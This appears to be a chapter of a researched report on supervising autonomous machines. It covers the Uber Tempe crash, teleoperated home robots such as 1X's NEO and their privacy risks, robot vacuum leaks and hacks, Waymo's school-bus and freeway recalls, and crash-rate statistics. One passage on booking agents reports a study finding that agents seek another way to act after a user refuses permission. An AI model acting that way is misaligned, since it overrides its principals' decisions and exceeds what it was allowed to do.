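Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and technology interact, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term compares the human operator, who shields the technology from blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

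The Tempe crash partly fits this description. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor, although Uber had given one person a job that people do badly and had removed the safeguards around her. But the operator did have control, with a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to react, and she was watching a television show. Her supervision could have prevented this death, so she was not there only to take the blame.

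There is also some evidence that supervisors prevent harm. In one of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car instead, which was probably the better outcome. But it's less clear that supervised automation makes driving safer overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Nissans and BMWs with Level 2 systems didn't crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars were from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse. Supervision seems to work only in some conditions, many of which designers control.

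A supervisor needs enough time to react. Uber's software waited one second for its operator to take over, but even drivers in a simulator who had barely looked away needed 1.5 seconds on average. That one-second wait could help only an operator who had already noticed the danger.

People who approve an agent's actions also need the right information. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action. A traveller could then skim a request to reserve a hotel room with free cancellation and look more closely at one to book a non-refundable flight.

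The supervisor's decision also has to be binding. The same study notes that agents look for another way to do something after a user refuses permission. If a traveller turns down a £300 hotel room, the agent shouldn't book it through a different website. A safety monitor likewise needs clear authority to stop the car even when a remote operator is driving it.

Supervision also has to be bearable for the people doing it. Aurora tells its remote staff to leave their workstations completely during breaks, restricts personal devices at their desks, and has a policy against punishing anyone who reports fatigue. A safety driver needs similar protection, as well as a second person or an alert that works even when the driver hasn't noticed the danger. Developers of booking agents can reduce the workload more easily, by having the agent ask fewer questions.

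## Remote operators and cameras inside the home

A remote operator who helps a household robot sees a kitchen or a bedroom and whoever is in it, while one who helps a driverless car sees a public street. Watching the home more closely may prevent more accidents, but it also shows the operator more of the family's life, so oversight can harm the family even if the robot never causes an accident.

The privacy problem is greatest with teleoperation, because the person controlling the robot needs live video clear enough to tell a wine glass from a plastic cup, and that video also shows the mail on the counter.

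### How NEO's operators work

The American company 1X opened pre-orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO's every movement in an early press trial. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. 1X was open about the remote control, and sells the remote helper as a feature called Expert Mode.

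The "expert" is a 1X employee in the United States. The owner schedules a session and gives the expert access by voice command or phone. The expert sees through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about adult eye level, according to SMARTmania. Rings on the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot must not enter.

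1X also limits what NEO can do. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the company has initially blocked NEO from cooking, and that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says the robot can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. Limits like these prevent some accidents without anyone watching the robot.

### Finishing a chore and collecting data

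The NESS (2025) quotes 1X's website, which says that an expert can guide NEO through an unfamiliar chore, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". The expert needs only live video to finish the chore, so 1X could delete any footage afterward. Training NEO requires recordings, which people may have to watch again to label them. An owner might welcome help with the chore but not want 1X to keep the footage.

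But 1X needs the footage. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," Børnich says in Ynetnews' *NEO*. Real homes are especially useful for training because each one has different objects in different places. SMARTmania reports that Børnich expects people who buy NEO in 2026 to share data under a kind of social contract. It adds that sharing is optional and that 1X promises the robot will work without it. Børnich has also described privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner provides. That puts some pressure to share data on an owner who has paid $20,000 for a robot that can't yet do much.

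Owners can opt out of some collection and sharing of data from the video feed, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Opting out works best before the first session, because 1X can delete a video but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. In an informal poll of WhatsApp followers for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 48 of the 870 who answered were happy to let NEO train in their homes. Another 409 were unsure but still liked the idea of a housekeeping robot.

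1X's published terms are much less detailed than its promises. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website matters such as payment details and cookies. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras, operator sessions or other people in the home, and it sets no fixed period for keeping data. The *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't mention teleoperation or recordings either. They refer customers to terms of sale that 1X shows them only at the time of purchase. A customer could therefore pay a deposit without any contractual promise about recordings, although 1X refunds deposits until 14 days after inviting the customer to buy.

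Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, which covers an industrial robot, states that the company deletes one category of cloud data within 10 days after a customer's account closes.

### From announcement to delivery

When 1X launched NEO, Børnich said that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning" (DroneXL, 2025). 1X later announced in a press release that NEO was starting to learn on its own. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected operators to control the first robots when they reached American homes at the end of 2026. SMARTmania reports that the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks alone.

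It isn't clear how many homes have a 1X robot. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile on an investor's website, states that "initial consumer deployments" have begun, which may mean a small number of early customers. Buyers outside the US will wait until at least 2027. The privacy controls are much the same as those 1X announced in 2025. These accounts of the controls rely on the company's description rather than on tests in customers' homes.

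NEO's rivals are further from reaching customers' homes. According to SMARTmania, remote staff partly controlled the Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in 2024, and Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. Primary Ignition's *Xpeng Iron Robot Production Line Commissioned Before Mass Output Begins* (2026) reports that Tesla now plans to start selling Optimus in the second half of 2027.

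1X presents teleoperation as a step toward autonomy. A commentary in The Robot Report argues that 1X should instead make it a lasting service, with remote workers operating robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. The commentary accepts that this raises privacy concerns. A lasting service would also remove one of the main justifications for collecting data now, which is that the robot will need less human help later.

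A human cleaner sees the same rooms as a remote operator, but the family can meet the cleaner and knows when they have left, and a cleaner doesn't normally film the house.

### What robot vacuums have already exposed

Robot vacuums are much simpler than NEO, but they have been in homes for years, and many have cameras and microphones. People with permission to see images from the vacuums have leaked some of them, and hackers have broken into the devices.

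In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed people at home, including a child and a woman on the toilet. iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, which hires contractors to label data. Workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of them in private groups on Facebook and Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). The workers had access to the images as part of their job, so the leak didn't require hacking a robot.

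iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the images came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. Nearly a dozen testers then contacted reporters, and MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined agreements they had signed. The documents allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning but never stated that other people would look at them. iRobot replied that tests that collected images for labelling had additional terms. It told the people in the 15 images about the leak, but didn't answer when asked whether it would tell other testers.

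Outsiders have gained access to robot vacuums made by Ecovacs, a Chinese manufacturer. The security researcher Dennis Giese warned the company about flaws in December 2023. He said it didn't respond, and that it played down the risk after he published some details the following August (Kowatek, 2024, *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you*). *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024) describes how Australian reporters then photographed a consenting owner, who had three children under school age, through his vacuum's camera without entering the building.

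Strangers took over at least three Ecovacs robot vacuums in Minnesota, Texas and California during one week in May 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) reports that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, opened his app and found someone using his vacuum's live camera and remote control. Racist abuse also came from the vacuum.

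Ecovacs blamed this on credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services, according to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). But PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family* reports that the abuse continued after Swenson changed his password, so a stolen password may not fully explain it. Two South Korean agencies tested six popular vacuums and found weak protection in three, including a later Ecovacs model, according to ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*.

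A flaw in the DJI Romo robot vacuum affected far more homes. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in February that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had been trying to steer his own vacuum with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could access their live cameras and microphones and generate floor plans of the homes (DroneDJ, 2026). A social media post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number at over 10,000. Both figures count the robots he could access, not the homes that someone watched.

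DJI had fixed the flaw by 18 February, according to Keller (2026) in *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots*. A weaker source, Barrientos's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums*, reports that other flaws remained after several updates.

The Romo case is probably the most relevant to humanoids. A company that lets its staff connect to any customer's robot needs a central system to control access, and one mistake in that system can expose every home at once. An intruder who takes control of a robot vacuum can look, listen and drive it around, while one who takes control of a robot with hands might also be able to open the front door.

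### People who never agreed

Consent means little unless a person knows what they are agreeing to, can refuse without losing much, and can change their mind. Household robots make this difficult because one person accepts the terms but everyone in the house appears on camera. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, criticized iRobot's agreements for this in MIT Technology Review. iRobot had encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, "including children", out of the robot's way, which is hard to do in a family home.

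Guests may not know that anyone is watching. 1X gives preparing for a dinner party as an example of a job for an expert, so a guest who arrives early could walk into a kitchen where a stranger is watching through the robot's cameras. The guest could leave, but few people would walk out of a friend's dinner over this. The host should at least tell guests beforehand or end the session before they arrive.

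Parents make many decisions for young children, and whether to allow a camera in the home could be one of them. But a company may still have the footage when the child grows up, and a 12-year-old may reasonably object to a camera that their parents don't mind.

For a paid carer or cleaner, the home is a workplace, and someone who fears losing the job may accept the cameras without really agreeing to them. The person receiving care may have dementia and be unable to understand the arrangement. They may also have the most to gain from a robot that can call for help after a fall.

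A landlord could accept the robot's terms before a tenant moves into a furnished flat. The pre-order terms for NEO seem to rule this out, because they allow only personal, domestic use by the buyer, but they don't protect a lodger in the buyer's own home. SMARTmania reports that owners can also operate NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, with a phone and a headset. A person who moved out after a separation might therefore be able to look around a former partner's home without involving 1X's staff. Requiring the owner's approval for each session protects the owner from operators, but it doesn't stop the owner from using the robot to watch other people in the home.

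One improvement would be to let anyone in the room end a session by voice. A walking robot might need a moment to steady itself before stopping, but it could cut the video immediately if it didn't need the operator to do so.

### How much watching is worth it

This example uses invented numbers to show how much more of home life constant watching could expose. Suppose a robot works 1,000 hours a year and makes two dangerous mistakes. An operator who watches constantly prevents half of them, or one a year. An operator who watches only when the robot asks for help looks into the home for 20 hours a year. The robot asks in time before 40% of its dangerous mistakes, and the operator prevents three-quarters of those, or an average of 0.6 a year.

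| Arrangement | Hours a year that someone sees into the home | Accidents prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | 0 | 0 |
| Someone watches when the robot asks | 20 | 0.6 |
| Someone watches constantly | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Watching only on request gives 60% of the protection of constant watching with 2% of the viewing time. Constant watching prevents one more accident every two and a half years, but a stranger sees into the home for an extra 2,450 hours. That much extra viewing isn't worthwhile to prevent a broken vase, but it may be to prevent a robot from falling on a toddler. The family could also keep the robot away from the toddler, which doesn't require a camera operator.

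The result depends heavily on how well the robot recognises trouble. If it never asked for help in time, operators who watch only on request would prevent nothing. A company might therefore want to watch more closely during the first months, when the robot is least reliable and the family knows least about what it has agreed to.

### Blurring, barred rooms, lights and local processing

Blurring hides people but not the rest of the home. SMARTmania points out that an operator would still see the dirty dishes and the letters on the table. The software also has to find a person before it can blur them, and it might miss a child who is half under a blanket. It can't erase people from the picture, because the operator needs to see where they are to keep the robot from bumping into them. Blurring also doesn't hide conversations. *1X NEO*, from the anonymous online directory Robots in Life, lists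 audio masking among NEO's controls, but this is weak evidence that the masking works.

Barring the robot from a room is more dependable, because a camera that never enters the bathroom can't film much of it, though it can still film through an open door. Reports differ on how NEO's room restriction works. Ynetnews describes a ban on entering under remote control, while SMARTmania writes that the robot won't go in at all, so it can't clean a barred bathroom. The robot also needs some kind of map to tell rooms apart, and the Romo flaw exposed floor plans as well as video.

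A light can warn everyone present, including people who never saw the terms. Meta (2026) says it tested the brightness and blinking of the recording light on its camera glasses so that people can see it in daylight, and that the camera stops working if someone covers the light. These are the company's own claims about a different product, but the design is sensible because blocking the warning also stops the camera. Researchers found no such light on Ecovacs robots, according to Techcom, a poor-quality copy of a press report. Some models were supposed to play a spoken warning, but an intruder could remove it.

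NEO's coloured rings show that an expert is connected, but not necessarily whether the robot is recording, since it also needs its cameras when it works alone. A guest would have to know what the colours mean, and would still have no say in whether the session continued.

If a robot processes video on board, it doesn't have to send it anywhere. Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, says its Iron humanoid runs its AI model on board and so needs no teleoperation. Primary Ignition reports that no Iron has yet reached a paying customer, so nobody has shown that this works in ordinary homes. NEO reportedly runs basic behaviours on board too, but it has to stream video whenever an expert takes over, which is when a stranger sees the most. On-board processing also doesn't help if someone hacks the robot, or if the maker collects recordings for training. Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using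 Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) notes that Ecovacs's privacy policy let the company keep and use recordings that owners had deleted in the app.

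## Finding and correcting failures after release

A company finds out what its machines do wrong from recordings that also intrude on a family's privacy. When a machine makes a mistake that nobody foresaw, the company has to notice it, work out the cause, temporarily keep the machines out of similar situations, change the software, and check that the change worked. If the check reveals more failures, the company has to start again.

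Waymo has gone through these steps twice with most of the dates on public record, once over school buses and once over freeway work zones. It reported no collisions from the bus violations or from its cars entering closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, so a regulator who looked only at crash reports would have missed these incidents.

### Eight weeks to update the fleet

The software that made some Waymo cars drive past stopped school buses was in wide use by mid-September 2025. The first violation Waymo traced to it happened about a week later.

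| Date | Days since first known violation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 0 | A Waymo car slows for a school bus, then passes it |
| 17 October | 25 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | 38 | Waymo decides on an urgent repair |
| 5 November | 44 | The first cars get the update |
| 17 November | 56 | The whole fleet has it |
| 2 December | 71 | Waymo decides on a recall |
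| 10 December | 79 | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | 410 | NHTSA begins to investigate whether the repair worked |

Waymo gave most of these dates to NHTSA in its recall filing. Its own monitoring caught the first violation, and the update reached all 3,067 cars in 12 days. Most of the delay came before Waymo decided on a repair. Its engineers found the cause in October (Waymo doesn't give the day) while studying a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that month, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known violation and the end of the update.

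Waymo doesn't mention restricting its cars near schools during those eight weeks. On 20 November the Austin school district asked it to stop driving in the district while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The update was complete by then, so Waymo may have thought a pause unnecessary. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo had less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from the buses.

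Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, also asked Waymo whether it had paused or planned to pause, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's recall didn't change the cars, which already had the new software, but it put the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific repair to check.

### Whether the bus repair worked

A company can estimate how long its cars must go without a violation before the silence means much. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every 4.25 days. If the repair had done nothing and citations kept arriving at random at the same rate, the chance of seeing none for $t$ days would be

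$$e^{-t/4.25}$$

which is 39% after four days and about 4% after 14. Two quiet weeks after 17 November would therefore have been fairly good evidence that the repair had worked, though Waymo should have waited a little longer because schools close for Thanksgiving.

The Austin school district listed 19 violations in its letter of 20 November and reported a 20th citation by 1 December. It also told NHTSA that five violations had happened in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update. Even so, before Waymo decided on the recall, it had a warning that the problem wasn't over, and its filing still gave the November software as the remedy.

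Waymo's diagnosis was probably too narrow. The company had received 20 citations in Austin alone but linked only 12 to the fault it had found, so at least eight had another cause or Waymo hadn't matched them to it. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not have prevented an incident the following January, when a car stopped correctly for a bus and then passed it because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

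Almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it on 6 November 2026 and announced it on 9 November. NHTSA (2026) wrote that most of the incidents reported during its original investigation happened after the remedy date.

This shows that the violations continued after the update, but the update may still have made them less frequent. The fleet drove for about eight weeks between the first known violation and the end of the update, and for nearly a year afterwards, with more cars. If, for example, 40 incidents occurred in the first period and 60 in the second, the rate fell from five a week to about 1.2, a drop of about three-quarters.

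Waymo told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If the violations stopped in March, the 60 in this example happened within about 17 weeks, or 3.5 a week, and the recall repair would have achieved much less than whatever Waymo changed later.

A citation also requires someone to detect the violation. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching. Atlanta's six known cases therefore don't show that Waymo's cars behaved better there. For the same reason, eight months without a citation is meaningful evidence in Austin but much weaker evidence elsewhere. Schools were also on holiday for part of that time.

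### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway trips in November 2025, starting with Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

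Despite those measures, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time the restriction was to last until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes.

Waymo's recall filing of 17 June described the remedy only in general terms. An amended version, sent to NHTSA on 2 July, gives more detail. Besides changing how the software recognises and ranks work zones, Waymo improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles there. It also changed its operations to identify planned work zones better, and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered one. These last changes would help even if the software kept making mistakes. If the seven cars in May entered one after another, an alert about the first might have kept out the other six.

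The two repairs took a similar amount of time:

| Interval | School buses | Work zones |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to first updated car | 44 days | 66 days |
| First known event to whole fleet updated | 56 days | 79 days |
| First known event to recall filing | 79 days | 67 days |
| Whole fleet updated to next reported failure | 14 days or less | About 94 days |

Accounts differ on when freeway service resumed. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported on 29 July that the cars were starting to return. A day later Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected them back on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days". Waymo may have started in June with empty cars or in other cities and let Bay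 Area passengers back on five weeks later, but it didn't explain in its filing what "operations" covers.

Waymo then added freeway trips in Austin in September, so by autumn it offered them in five areas, including Miami. Its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes.

That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, against 13 in 38 days in the spring. The June repair may still have partly worked, because Waymo had more cars and more freeway areas in the autumn, and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would need the number of work zones the cars passed in each period. But cars were still entering closed lanes, which the repair was meant to prevent, and three months without a reported failure hadn't been long enough to reveal the problem.

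Waymo's spring incidents happened on just three dates. A day without incidents may only mean that no car encountered a closure it would have failed at, and seven failures at one set of cones amount to little more than one test. Waymo would have learned more from counting how many different closures its cars had handled correctly than from counting days without incidents.

### California's ban

The best-known of the autumn incidents involved three Waymo cars that entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Its date is uncertain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) put it on 5 November, according to an AP report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Rivers also dates it to 5 November, the day before a Waymo tried to get round the Highway Patrol's traffic break. However, the recall documents list three incidents on 9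 November, the same number as the cars near Burlingame.

The total is 11 whether the Burlingame incident happened on 5 or 9 November. If it happened on 5 November, the Burlingame cars are probably among the first eight incidents, and three more cars entered closed lanes four days later. If it happened on 9 November, the DMV's date is wrong. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three cars entered on separate occasions, which may have added to the confusion.

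On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", but it did not make the ban public until the 17th. By then Waymo had also restricted freeway trips elsewhere, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported the national suspension that day. Waymo had taken a day to restrict freeway driving in May, but the autumn ban came 41 days after the incidents began. Rivers reports that Waymo stopped the trips nationwide only after California had acted.

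The DMV now also does part of the checking. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must give the agency evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then decide whether the cars can return to freeways. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it look for remaining faults with someone there to brake.

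Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. For now, Waymo is keeping the vehicles off freeways while it works on the software. Freeway trips had not resumed by 30 November.

### Who noticed

| Failure | Who is known to have noticed it |
|---|---|
| School bus passed on 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring |
| School bus passed in Atlanta | A local television station that aired a video |
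| School buses passed in Austin | The school district, using cameras on its buses |
| Work zone entered on 18 May 2026 | A passenger and the police who chased the car |
| Traffic break on 6 November 2026 | The Highway Patrol and people who shared a video |

The top two rows may describe the same event. CBT News dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September, the day of Waymo's first known violation. Michigan Public (2025) reports that WXIA-TV aired the video that month. NHTSA opened its investigation in response to a media report, so Waymo may well have known about the car before the regulator did. NHTSA then inferred from the fleet's mileage that other, earlier incidents were likely, although Waymo could have looked up how many there were.

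How Waymo learned of the work zone failures is less clear. The passenger posted about his ride on 19 May, the day the committee met, but the filing doesn't show whether Waymo first learned of the failures from its own monitoring, the police or the post. It also doesn't show how Waymo found the Phoenix incidents.

Outside evidence is useful even when a company's monitoring is good. If a car's software doesn't recognise a closed lane, its logs may show an ordinary drive on an open road, and an automatic search for errors may find nothing. A school bus camera records the car whether or not the car's software recognised the situation. The district also used its bus cameras to keep its own count, which let it dispute Waymo's claim to have fixed the problem.

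### Koopman's objection to quick fixes

Writing in June 2026, before the autumn incidents, Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had three times made a quick fix, kept driving and then had more failures. The failures involved school buses, flooded roads and work zones. All three recalls came after prominent news stories. He accepts that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls, but asks what other problems Waymo may have fixed without a recall because no reporter noticed.

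He is particularly doubtful about operational restrictions, such as telling cars to avoid mapped work zones. These depend on the company knowing where every hazard is, and a road crew can put out cones that aren't on any map. He thinks Waymo should have begun an urgent review after the single incident on 11 April. According to the filing, the committee first met nine days later, by which time five more cars had entered work zones.

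Waymo describes its two November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into harder driving conditions. There is a good case for fast updates. Waymo owns all the cars, so one correction changes how the whole fleet drives, without thousands of owners having to visit a garage. Koopman himself mentions that only about 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend, but those drivers had to be caught one by one. If a new release makes a car less likely to pass a school bus, keeping the old one for months of extra tests could put more children in danger.

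Fast updates can also spread a fault. The bus violations began after a routine release changed how the cars predict what others will do, and that release reached the whole fleet too. Sending an update to a few cars first can help the company notice such side effects, but only if those cars meet enough school buses. Waymo distributed the November repair over 12 days.

More time does not guarantee a better repair either. Waymo had updated its cars for police hand signals by 6 November, about six months after the collision that led to that recall. The June repair for work zones followed two committee reviews, a month of restricted driving and a formal recall, but cars were entering closed lanes again in October. Koopman's criticism therefore applies to slower repairs as well as quick fixes. In both cases, Waymo's weak step was deciding that a repair had worked.

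A reader who commented on Koopman's article supported the investigation but asked whether people should accept robotaxis that do worse in rare situations if they save lives overall. A company can often avoid that choice by restricting its cars only where they fail. After California's ban, Waymo still gave more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Suspending service near Austin's schools for a few hours on school days would also have left most of the service running.

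Koopman suggests a points system for robotaxis like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop or to avoid the conditions where they happen. This would have brought in restrictions earlier in both cases. The limit would have to take account of distance, because a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will collect more points than any person and could otherwise lose its licence for a rate of violations that would be excellent in a human. A points system would also favour companies that operate where nobody has cameras to record violations.

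### Warehouses, bookings and homes

There is much less evidence about other kinds of autonomous AI, and most of it comes from cases that companies, researchers or reporters chose to publish. These accounts rarely give dates for each step, so it isn't possible to calculate intervals like Waymo's.

Amazon has some of the best data for detecting failures. It records movement across whole warehouse floors, so it could in principle trace a jam or a near miss back to the robot that started it. It could also pause one floor while the others kept working. An outside inspector might learn from injury records that more people were getting hurt at one site, but would need Amazon's own data to connect the injuries to a software release.

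A booking agent's mistakes are spread among people who don't know one another. If an agent books the wrong date for 20 travellers, each sees one bad ticket and may think they gave a careless instruction. The developer could find the pattern in its logs, and an airline might notice a run of cancellations from the same agent. But nobody collects all the mistakes in one place, as the Austin school district did with violations. The failures of Anthropic's shop are public because Anthropic and Andon Labs wrote about them and let journalists try the system.

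Outsiders have often found the security flaws in household robots, as they did with the Ecovacs and DJI vacuums. Official tests like South Korea's can also find weak protection, but testing a few models can't show what happens in customers' homes.

Physical mistakes are harder still for outsiders to see. If a humanoid robot drops a pan near a child, the family knows, and the maker may know if an operator was connected or the robot sent back a recording. If the family has switched off data sharing to protect its privacy, the maker is less likely to learn of the accident. One solution would be to keep the recording on the robot and let the family send in the minute around an accident, but the maker still wouldn't learn of near misses that nobody at home noticed.

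## What crash statistics can and cannot show

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, but the company reports that they injure people far less often than human drivers do. That claim is based on crash rates, so it depends on what counts as a crash, how many miles the cars drove, and which human drivers Waymo compares them with.

### What a crash rate counts

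A crash rate is normally the number of a fleet's vehicles that crash per million miles the fleet drives. Raw counts aren't much use when a fleet is growing. The L.A. Times reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but that its crash rate is falling.

Crash rates depend on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would have a rate of 3.3, and Waymo points out that it would look almost twice as dangerous if that rate were compared with the 1.9.

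The threshold for counting a crash matters even more. Robotaxi companies have had to report very minor contact, while human drivers often don't report it. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives rates of 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles across seven groups of human-driven, supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco. Police records give a rate of about 2.4 for human drivers in the wider area. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what each source counts.

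### An outside count of Waymo's crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the threshold in *Rise of the machines* by reading the companies' crash reports one by one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, paid for the study. The study is still a preprint and relies on Waymo's published mileage and the companies' own descriptions of their crashes.

For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They judged that 159 of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 met this test or might have. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, a rate of 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68%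 lower, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range that fits the data) of 60% to 75%.

The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller gap in San Francisco, and the study's figures support this. About 53% of the human-driver crashes that police recorded in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Police around San Francisco may therefore record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower.

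### Waymo's own studies

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed paper and built its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026. On its Waymo Safety Impact page, the company reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

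The table compares the results by type of crash. The first two columns cover crashes with injuries, and the third covers any crash that someone would probably have reported to the police. In the third column, 1 means the same rate as human drivers, and the brackets give the 95% interval. The categories don't match exactly. The single-vehicle figure in the first column comes from a summary on the website Human Progress, and the other figures in that column come from Waymo.

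| Crash type | Kusano and colleagues | Waymo, to June 2026 (crashes against benchmark) | Teoh and colleagues, ratio to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 96% fewer | 96% fewer (15 against 404) | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 93% fewer | 97% fewer (2 against 72) | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 92% fewer | 93% fewer (7 against 93) | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 82% fewer | 86% fewer (9 against 65) | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
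| Motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 82% fewer (8 against 43) | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists, so their interval includes both a large improvement and a much worse record, and the studies may not really disagree about cyclists. The evidence is much firmer for intersections and single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's smallest statistically significant reduction in injury crashes is for rear-end collisions, with 88 against a benchmark of 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often than into human-driven ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

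Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries also comes from very few crashes. Its figures imply about three, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. A count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

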